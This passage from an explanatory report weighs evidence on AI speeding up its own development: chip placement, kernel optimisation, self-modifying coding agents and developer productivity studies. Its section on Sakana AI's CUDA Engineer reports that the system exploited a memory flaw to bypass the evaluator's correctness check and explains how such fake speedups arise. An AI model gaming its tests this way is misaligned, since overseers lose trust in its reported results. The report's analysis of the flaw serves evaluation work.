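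Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 tests used too little computing power. Google had trained with 16 GPUs and 512 collectors, copies of the program that try out layouts to gather experience, while the UCSD group had used 8 GPUs and 26 collectors. For the new tests, the group raised the number of collectors to 256. This still fell short of Google's set-up, but the group cites work by Google researchers suggesting that more collectors mostly speed up training rather than improve its results. As a check, the group ran the version of Ariane that Google had published and reached a cost of 0.761, slightly better than Google's 0.787. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

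Goldie and colleagues also said that training had stopped too early, while the network was still improving. Cheng and colleagues doubled the recommended number of training rounds and restarted failed runs on the larger designs up to twice. Annealing and human designers still did better overall. The longer runs also showed that training was unreliable. With identical settings on the same machine, one run could produce a good layout and another none.

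The earlier test chips also used older processes, of 45 and 12 nanometres. In the processes used for modern TPUs, wires run short of space at lower densities. The new tests include a free academic model of a 7-nanometre process and Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane. On Google's version, annealing produced wires 14% shorter than AlphaChip's. On a copy four times as large, annealing's wires were 12% shorter, and it needed 10 hours of computing compared with AlphaChip's 189. An outdated process doesn't explain AlphaChip's worse results on these circuits, although none of them is a TPU block.

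Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software that came out years later and might have borrowed its ideas. The UCSD group tested this objection by running a 2019 version of Cadence's placer on Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre process. The placer's layout had wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

The two sides also disagree about the cost formula. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good AlphaChip layouts by estimated cost and by final results, then compared the rankings. The agreement was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in 2023 that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, citing language models, which learn by predicting the next word. But a better score on a weak proxy needn't mean a better chip. For BlackParrot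 in the 12-nanometre process, the human layout scores much worse than AlphaChip's (1.105 against 0.825, where lower is better), yet it needs 29% less wire and 5% less power.

### What only Google's data could settle

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip comes from a blind test that Google ran in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible for it ranked anonymous layouts by their final results, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues say that the commercial placers' licences forbid publishing such comparisons.

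This result and the UCSD group's could both be correct. A network trained on 20 TPU blocks should do best on other TPU blocks and may do less well on public processor designs. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the company hasn't released the blocks. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that outsiders can't call the claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks.

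AlphaChip's use in several generations of TPUs is also evidence that its layouts are good, since the TPU team would be unlikely to keep using bad ones. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google cares far more about its TPUs than about a research paper, and they recall that the team took a long time to trust the layouts. But this doesn't show how much worse the TPUs would have been with the best commercial software.

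As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the 2021 results by anyone else. Other researchers are trying to fix the method's weaknesses. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes the early reinforcement learning placers as slow and often weak on large designs, and criticises the field for still relying mostly on estimated wirelength. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of writing it as a formula. In *See it to Place it* (2026), Google's general-purpose model Gemini guides other placement programs. General models are also being used in other parts of chip design. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in the company's own AI chip.

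### Better than which alternative?

The UCSD group's measurements for BlackParrot in the 12-nanometre process show how much a reported gain depends on the comparison. Every row below describes the same AlphaChip layout.

| Compared with | AlphaChip's wires are | AlphaChip's power use is |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 16% shorter | 2% lower |
| Simulated annealing | 15% longer | 2% higher |
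| RePlAce | 33% longer | 3% higher |
| Human designers | 41% longer | 5% higher |
| Cadence's placer | 51% longer | 5% higher |

This is one of AlphaChip's worst cases. On another processor in the same process, it produced slightly shorter wires than annealing. But readers would conclude that learning from earlier chips had clearly improved the results if they saw only the first row, and that the whole approach was a mistake if they saw only the last.

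A recursive loop should be compared with whatever the designers would otherwise have used. Without AlphaChip, Google's engineers would still have placed the macros, by hand or with the best software they could buy. The loop contributes the difference between those chips and the ones they actually made. If Cadence's placer does better on a given block, a 1% improvement to AlphaChip changes nothing, because a sensible engineer would still use Cadence's layout. The loop gain is zero until AlphaChip overtakes the alternative.

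Claims about saved time also need a comparison with existing software. Google says AlphaChip takes hours to do what takes people weeks or months. But it saves no time over a commercial program that finishes in minutes, unless that program's layouts need a lot of repair. NVIDIA compares its cell-design program with eight engineers working for ten months, which also leaves open how much time the program saves over existing software.

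Between their two studies, Cheng and colleagues improved their annealing program with a technique from 1994 that runs many searches side by side and periodically replaces the worse ones with copies of the best. The new version reached cost-function values up to 26% lower while using a quarter as many processors. A learned tool can therefore lose its advantage simply because somebody improves the baseline.

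### From shorter wires back to a better placer

Even if a future version of AlphaChip beats every alternative, its advantage has to pass through several steps before it can improve the next version.

Shorter wires use less power, but the size of the saving varies widely. On MemPool, a design with many small processor cores, Cadence's placer cut wirelength by 14% and power by 8% compared with AlphaChip in the 12-nanometre process, a power saving of 0.57% for each 1% cut in wirelength. On BlackParrot it cut wirelength by 34% and power by 5%, or 0.15% for each 1%. On Ariane in the 45-nanometre process, its wires were 19% shorter but power use was 2% higher.

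The saving in one block then has to noticeably reduce the whole chip's power use, and that reduction has to make AI training cheaper. In the best case, all of the chip's power goes to such blocks and electricity is the only limit on training, so 1% less power allows 1% more computing. More cautious guesses are that those blocks use half of the chip's power and that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of training.

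Finally, more computing has to produce better layouts. In one of the UCSD group's runs on the largest version of Ariane, the score jumped after about 50 hours and then improved by only 4% over the next 125. Total training time grew 3.5-fold over that period, so each 1% increase in training improved the score by about 0.03%.

| Step | Favourable case | More cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% shorter wires: saving in a block's power | 0.57% | 0.15% |
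| 1% less power in the blocks: saving for the chip | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% less power for the chip: extra computing | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% more computing: better layouts | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Loop gain (product of the four) | about 0.02 | about 0.0002 |

In the favourable case, a one-off 10% improvement in placement eventually grows to 10.2%. In the cautious case, the additional gain is too small to measure. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats a better score as equivalent to shorter wires and leaves out any gain in the chip's speed. Its last step may be too pessimistic for a company that stops training before the jump.

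But Google has little reason to stop early. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, training AlphaChip on BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process costs about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip at $450 million to $500 million. A company that spends that much won't cut short a $2,100 run to save money, so cheaper computing would hardly change how long it trains its placer. In the 2021 paper, AlphaChip also trained on GPUs rather than TPUs.

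More efficient chips might help more if they led to better language models that could write placement software or take over other parts of chip design. Goldie and Mirhoseini are now pursuing a version of this.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini launched Ricursive Intelligence in December 2025. According to VKTR, the company wants to use AI to design better chips, which would run better AI. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $4 billion less than two months after the launch. The investors include Sequoia and NVIDIA's venture capital arm. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, reports that the company had fewer than ten employees at the time and planned to shorten chip design from years to weeks.

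That plan covers much more of the work than macro placement does. Sequoia Capital estimates that human labour makes up 50% to 70% of the cost of designing a chip. If design took only a few weeks, manufacturing, testing and installation would still take perhaps six to twelve months. The full cycle, which now takes two to four years, would take about a year or less, so the loop could run three or four times as often. Better layouts could hardly shorten the cycle that much, even if AlphaChip outperformed every alternative.

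So far the company has published a general-purpose language model, Ripple-65B Preview, which it released in 2026 for anyone to download. The model is related to the one behind the company's chip design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a full development cost of $32 million and a score of 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, narrowly ahead of a much larger American model. It includes no results for any chip designed with the platform.

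Ricursive Intelligence started with a public training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI and changed the model's architecture, training settings and data. In tests on smaller models, these changes cut the computing needed to reach similar performance on code by a factor of up to 16. The company designed its model to run on NVIDIA's existing chips.

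## AI-written code in AI training, and its share of the total cost

A company can use a faster kernel on chips it already owns, without waiting years for new ones. AI-written kernels are therefore one of the quickest ways for an AI model to speed up the training of its successor. In the best-documented case, Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

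### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve imitates evolution, with a language model supplying the mutations. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a person first provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

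1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a piece of the existing code with its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
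5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, where the program can become a parent in turn.

Users can order the tests from least to most compute, so that bad candidates drop out early. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety of others, because a search that always starts from the current best can get stuck.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write many candidates quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model on a mathematical problem, the search found worse solutions. A better Gemini should therefore make a better AlphaEvolve, and the loop is recursive only if it does.

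### Results inside Google

The 23% gain came from better tiling. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles that suit its fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real TPUs, using half of a collection of matrix shapes that Google's users had needed. Tests on the other half showed that the new rule also works on shapes that weren't used in the search. The rule can't produce wrong answers, because it changes only how the chip divides up the calculation.

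The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say engineers would have needed several months, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published with their paper, gives the engineers' time as weeks.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5% for one important model. FlashAttention is an efficient method of computing attention, which a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Google runs this model at scale on GPUs, so the faster code makes the model cheaper to use but doesn't speed up training.

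A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. That capacity would otherwise sit idle, for example because a machine had run out of memory while its processor was not fully used. Google measured the gain after introducing the rule everywhere.

In the fourth result, AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU by removing some unnecessary bits from the hardware description. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the synthesis tools that process the description later found the same simplification independently, so the finished circuit was nearly the same as it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

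A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits was so counterintuitive and efficient that it went straight into the next generation of TPUs. The update also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, which had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the data written per request by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

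The update includes no figure for the power or area the new TPU circuit saves, and no new figure for Gemini's training time. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria had repeated the original 1% in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (December 2025). That figure is still the best available for estimating how much AlphaEvolve helps improve the models it runs on.

### Why 23% became 1%

Amdahl's law makes it possible to work out how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. If it became 1.23 times as fast, it needed 1/1.23 of its former time, or about 81%, which is a saving of 18.7%. Write p for the kernel's original share of training time. Then

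p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

p = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053

The kernel was therefore about 5% of training. This is the most that any improvement to it could save, however good AlphaEvolve becomes.

| Kernel speed compared with the original | Reduction in total training time |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Instant | 5.3% |

Google probably rounded the 1%. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of the run would be between about 3% and 8%. If "23%" meant that the kernel took 23% less time, its share would be 4.3%. In all of these cases, the kernel is not a large part of the run.

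A second 23% speedup of the same kernel would also save less, only 0.8% of the run, because the kernel takes up about 4.4% of the run after the first improvement. To save much more, AlphaEvolve has to speed up other parts of training. If it made every part 23% faster, the run would take about 19% less time. But engineers have already tuned many of these parts, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time spent moving data between chips.

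### What a 1% saving returns to the next AlphaEvolve

A faster kernel, like a faster compiler, produces the same output in less time. But Google can use the time a faster kernel saves for more training, which produces a better model.

A rough estimate of the loop gain needs three assumptions:

- Google uses all of the saved time to train the next Gemini for longer, giving it about 1% more computing.
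- The savings AlphaEvolve can find grow in proportion to the computing that went into its model.
- The next round offers as much room for improvement as this one did.

The next AlphaEvolve, being 1% better, would then save 1.01% of training time where the present one saved 1%. The extra 0.01% of computing available for training would make the following AlphaEvolve 0.01% better, so the loop gain is about 0.01. If training also gets its proportional share of the 0.7% recovered in the data centres, the loop gain rises to 0.017. At that gain, a one-off 10% improvement in AlphaEvolve would eventually become about 10.2%.

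The second assumption is the least certain, since nobody has measured how AlphaEvolve's savings depend on training compute. But the loop gain is small under almost any plausible value. If 1% more training compute increased the savings by 5%, the loop gain would still be under 0.1. The third assumption is probably too generous for a single kernel, though it may be fair for a company with many untuned kernels.

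Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months. For comparison, a company that doubles its training compute every year adds 1% about every five days.

The estimate leaves out two other routes. AlphaEvolve frees kernel engineers for other work, which may be worth more than the computing it saves. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future Gemini models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through search, which would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve as well, though they don't estimate by how much.

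### Other kernel-writing systems and their baselines

Some systems report much larger gains than 23%. As with chip placement, a lot depends on the comparison.

Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels mainly for the models that choose which advertisements to show. The company runs more than 1,500 such models on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on its own MTIA chips. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip, and the system reduces this to hours. It uses Claude, GPT-5 or Meta's own models to write candidates, and scores each by the formula

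score = running time of the PyTorch version / running time of the new kernel

Each kernel is compared with a version produced by the compiler in PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores zero. In Meta's tests, the new kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The highest figure was for a normalisation step on an MTIA chip, where earlier code had probably been tuned less than on NVIDIA's GPUs.

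A later post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), includes results for whole models, which are better evidence of the effect on total cost. One advertising model handled over 60% more requests on NVIDIA GPUs than a version that already had highly optimised kernels. Another trained with over 25% more throughput on MTIA chips, which reduces training time by about 20%. That saving is about twenty times what AlphaEvolve achieved for Gemini. But advertising models don't write kernels, so training them faster doesn't directly improve the next KernelEvolve.

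Meta does describe a recursive loop elsewhere in the system. Each search records what the model tried and how fast the resulting kernels ran, and Meta uses these records to train smaller models to write kernels. Better models should then find good kernels in fewer steps and produce better training data. Meta calls this a "virtuous cycle" but reports no figures for the improvement from one round to the next.

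In the hardest test of 2026, Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA let a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an attention kernel for seven days without human help (*AVO*, 2026). The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. Its final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Engineers had spent months tuning each of those by hand for the same GPU. In some settings with shorter texts, the difference was within measurement noise.

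The same approach gave a much larger gain on GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention. Together with Meta's results, this suggests that AI-written kernels give the largest gains where people have done the least tuning.

| What the AI system improved | Compared with | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation kernel on Meta's own chip | PyTorch | 17 times as fast |
| GatedDeltaNet kernel | An open-source library | 4.1 times as fast |
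| Standard attention kernel | FlashAttention-4 | 10.5% faster |
| Standard attention kernel | NVIDIA's cuDNN | 3.5% faster |

Beating cuDNN at all is impressive, because attention is among the most heavily tuned operations in AI. The agent also adapted its kernel to another common form of attention in about 30 minutes. However, the agent's knowledge base included the source code of FlashAttention-4, a competing kernel, so it could build on those methods.

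General-purpose coding agents can now do this work with little starting material. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), several agents received only PyTorch code, a task description, a test command and some reusable optimisation notes. They wrote and tuned kernels for an NVIDIA B200 GPU that ran faster than the PyTorch versions, without any human-written code in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming system. The work used about 1.9 billion tokens.

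A few extreme results can make the average speedup over many kernels misleading. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares systems on part of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. One system, KernelBlaster, has an average speedup of 10.2x on an H100 GPU, but its geometric mean, which extreme results affect much less, is 2.6x.

A large average speedup across kernels can have little effect on training costs. Suppose a model has ten kernels that take equally long, and an AI system makes one of them 91 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The average speedup is tenfold, but the whole model runs only 1.11 times as fast. In *Kernel Forge*, Brodsky (2026) makes the related complaint that developers mostly test these tools on isolated kernels with random data, when they should test whole models.

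### How a faulty evaluator inflated a gain

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", which it said produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that some of the kernels didn't work. According to Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, one user showed that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this and apologised, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

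Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such a flaw can work. An evaluator runs the original program to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel and compares the results. If both use the same region of memory, a kernel that does nothing can pass with an excellent time, because the original answer is still there. In other cases the model wrote a real kernel but never used it, and called an existing library function instead.

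*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Sakana AI researchers, measured the effect of such loopholes. An improved system got an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when the researchers removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake speedups reached 50 to 120 times. The tasks themselves caused part of the problem. Some compared new kernels with needlessly slow PyTorch code, and others had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could pass as a rounding error.

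Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and includes the calculations needed for training. Their system still beat PyTorch by up to 2.5 times on the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. The gains were smaller on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model during training. The improvements were real, but much smaller than the first announcement suggested.

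Other researchers now have to check for gaming before making comparisons. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) draws on Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it cheated or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

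An inflated speedup also inflates any estimate of the feedback loop's strength, though less than one might expect. For a kernel that takes up 5.3% of training time, a 3.13-fold speedup would save 3.6% of the total, and a 1.49-fold speedup would save 1.8%. A fake kernel saves nothing, because engineers can't use it, and it could ruin the training run if they failed to notice the fault. Google guarded against this by letting AlphaEvolve change only the tile sizes for the Gemini kernel, and by having experts check that the FlashAttention code was correct for all possible inputs.

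### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

AI systems can also improve the code that surrounds a model. A coding agent consists of a language model and its scaffolding, an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools and handles its answers. An agent that can edit programs can edit its own scaffolding. If an edit makes the agent better at programming, its next edit may be better too.

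STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues, was an early example. It uses one program to generate others and updates that program according to how well the others perform. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) objects that success at the tasks used in such systems doesn't always reflect skill at self-improvement. In the system it describes, the same agent solves programming problems and modifies its own code, so both jobs require programming.

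The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In every round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score highly and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, creating a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit programs.

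After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, did not change.

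Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved agents were also better at making further improvements. They ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. It progressed at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and it finished well behind the full system. This is good evidence that some improvements helped with later ones, but it doesn't show that each step was larger than the last, as a loop gain above 1 would require.

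A high score also did not reliably predict which agents would have the best descendants. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the new agent did worse than its parent, but further changes along the same line led to an agent better than all its predecessors. Later systems try to account for this. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which is closer to measuring the ability to improve. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) takes the evolutionary approach further with what it calls "comparative evolution".

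The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent with checked SWE-bench results but remained behind the best closed systems. The run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent, but they expect the underlying model to limit what scaffolding can achieve. The large gain is partly due to the first agent, which they had deliberately made simple.

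A test with a newer model supports both points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffolding solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved scaffolding 59.5%. The evolved scaffolding therefore still helped with a different model. But changing the model also raised the evolved agent's score by almost ten percentage points, without any further self-modification. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code to improve the model too. That would make each round far more expensive, because testing a change would require training a model.

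### Why cheap checking matters

Kernels suit AI systems because a computer can check them quickly, by comparing their output with the original program's and timing them. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. If each test had taken three months, Forethought's estimate for training a leading model, running 6,000 one after another would have taken 1,500 years.

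A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its output can be checked quickly and reliably. If one candidate in a thousand is an improvement, 6,000 attempts should produce about six improvements.

Much of AI research has no such check. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Researchers can test a new training method or data mix on a small model, but the result may not hold for a large one. Quick proxies can also be misleading. For example, AlphaChip's estimated cost was only weakly related to the quality of its finished layouts.

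The work that is easiest to automate this way is therefore the easiest to measure, which isn't necessarily where most of the time or money goes. More evaluators would widen the range of work that can be automated, and Novikov and colleagues expect successes like theirs to persuade people to build them. Somebody still has to decide what each evaluator should measure and close its loopholes. At JetBrains, a maker of programming tools that uses AlphaEvolve, engineers still control the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release.

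## From faster coding to faster research

Nobody can time research the way engineers time a kernel, so AI companies tend to report how much code their staff produce with AI. More code leads to a better model only if colleagues review and accept it, it becomes finished software or a completed experiment, and the experiment answers a question that matters. Part of the gain can disappear at each step, and researchers have now measured several of these steps.

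### Developers who only felt faster

In 2025 METR tested AI coding tools in a randomised trial. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, yet they thought it had sped them up by about 20%.

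Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The misjudgement still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies is employees' estimates of their own speed.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives two reasons. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. Many also ran several agents on different tasks at once.

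Both problems can hide a real gain. Suppose a developer has two tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for one and make no difference to the other. If the developer keeps the first task out of the trial, the trial shows no speedup, even though AI would cut the total time for the two tasks by a quarter. Similarly, a developer who runs three agents at once may finish three tasks in an hour, but the trial records an hour for each.

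*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data, starting from an overall speedup of about 6%, and finds effects between 5% and 25% depending on the context. Under assumptions chosen to favour high speedups, the overall figure rises to about 20%. Some posts said the follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost, which Bowley (2026) calls a misreading in *METR’s developer productivity research*. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR itself says that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

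### Twice as many pull requests

Company records avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to give up AI for a study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging them.

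The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, but this 2.09-fold rise also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. The main estimate is a 1.46-fold rise.

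Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give rises of just 14% and 18%, and the 18% rise is not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. But developers may use AI more when they have more work to do, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

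The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones. This may be one reason METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found no benefit, though its developers also had weaker models.

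The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring. But that measure misses security flaws and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company also achieved the doubling partly by changing how it reviewed code. If it had kept the old standard of human review, waiting for reviewers would probably have reduced the gain.

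### More code than finished software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched AI users with similar developers. They measured coding activity by commits, or saved sets of changes. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

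Much less of this reached users. Demirer and colleagues report that the 180% gain in commits came with 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. The losses are even clearer in Quartz's (2026) figures for the middle generation of tools, which it calls conversational assistants. The last column of the table below shows the percentage rise in each quantity for a 1% rise in the one before it, calculated by dividing the logarithms of the growth factors.

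| Quantity | Increase | Growth factor | Gain per 1% rise in the previous quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% | 8.4 | – |
| Code submitted for review | 65% | 1.65 | 0.24% |
| Finished releases | 20% | 1.2 | 0.36% |

Multiplying the two steps gives 0.09, so 1% more lines of code brought about 0.09% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. If we assume that both have equal weight in the CES formula, unlimited AI effort could raise output by only 26% without more human effort, which is close to the 30% rise in releases.

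They also found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Total usage is hard to raise because people have limited time for apps. Release counts are also an imperfect measure, because one release may contain much more than another. AI researchers often write code for a single experiment and never release it, so these percentages don't apply directly to an AI laboratory.

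### Eight times the code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a rise about as large as the one among Demirer's developers. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The company says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

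Some of this code wouldn't have existed without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so it probably didn't save four years of work.

Like the company that He and colleagues studied, Anthropic now produces code faster than people can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

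Large gains on a single task are also common. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. But the results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speedup of real training.

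### What the extra code implies for researchers

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise means for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, with their shares of the time as exponents, then

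researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Cobb-Douglas implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and the rest of research. If σ were lower, one would expect extra code to be worth less and the uplift to be much smaller. In Kwa's model it hardly changes:

| σ between code and other work | How much faster coding must be, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
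|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

This is because Kwa starts from the amount of code produced, not the speed of coding. When σ is low, researchers who can code faster soon have enough code and move on, so they would produce eight times the code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, they spend more of their day coding, so a smaller speedup per hour can explain the same output. In each case, the speed of coding and its usefulness roughly offset each other.

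That they offset each other so well is partly luck. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is proportional to

−ln M + (ln M)² / 2

where M is the growth in code output. This is zero when ln M is 2, so M is about 7.4, close to the eight that Anthropic reported. The estimate will become less reliable as output grows. If Anthropic's engineers merged 50 times as much code, the model would give an uplift of 7.1 at σ = 1 but only 3.7 at σ = 0.5.

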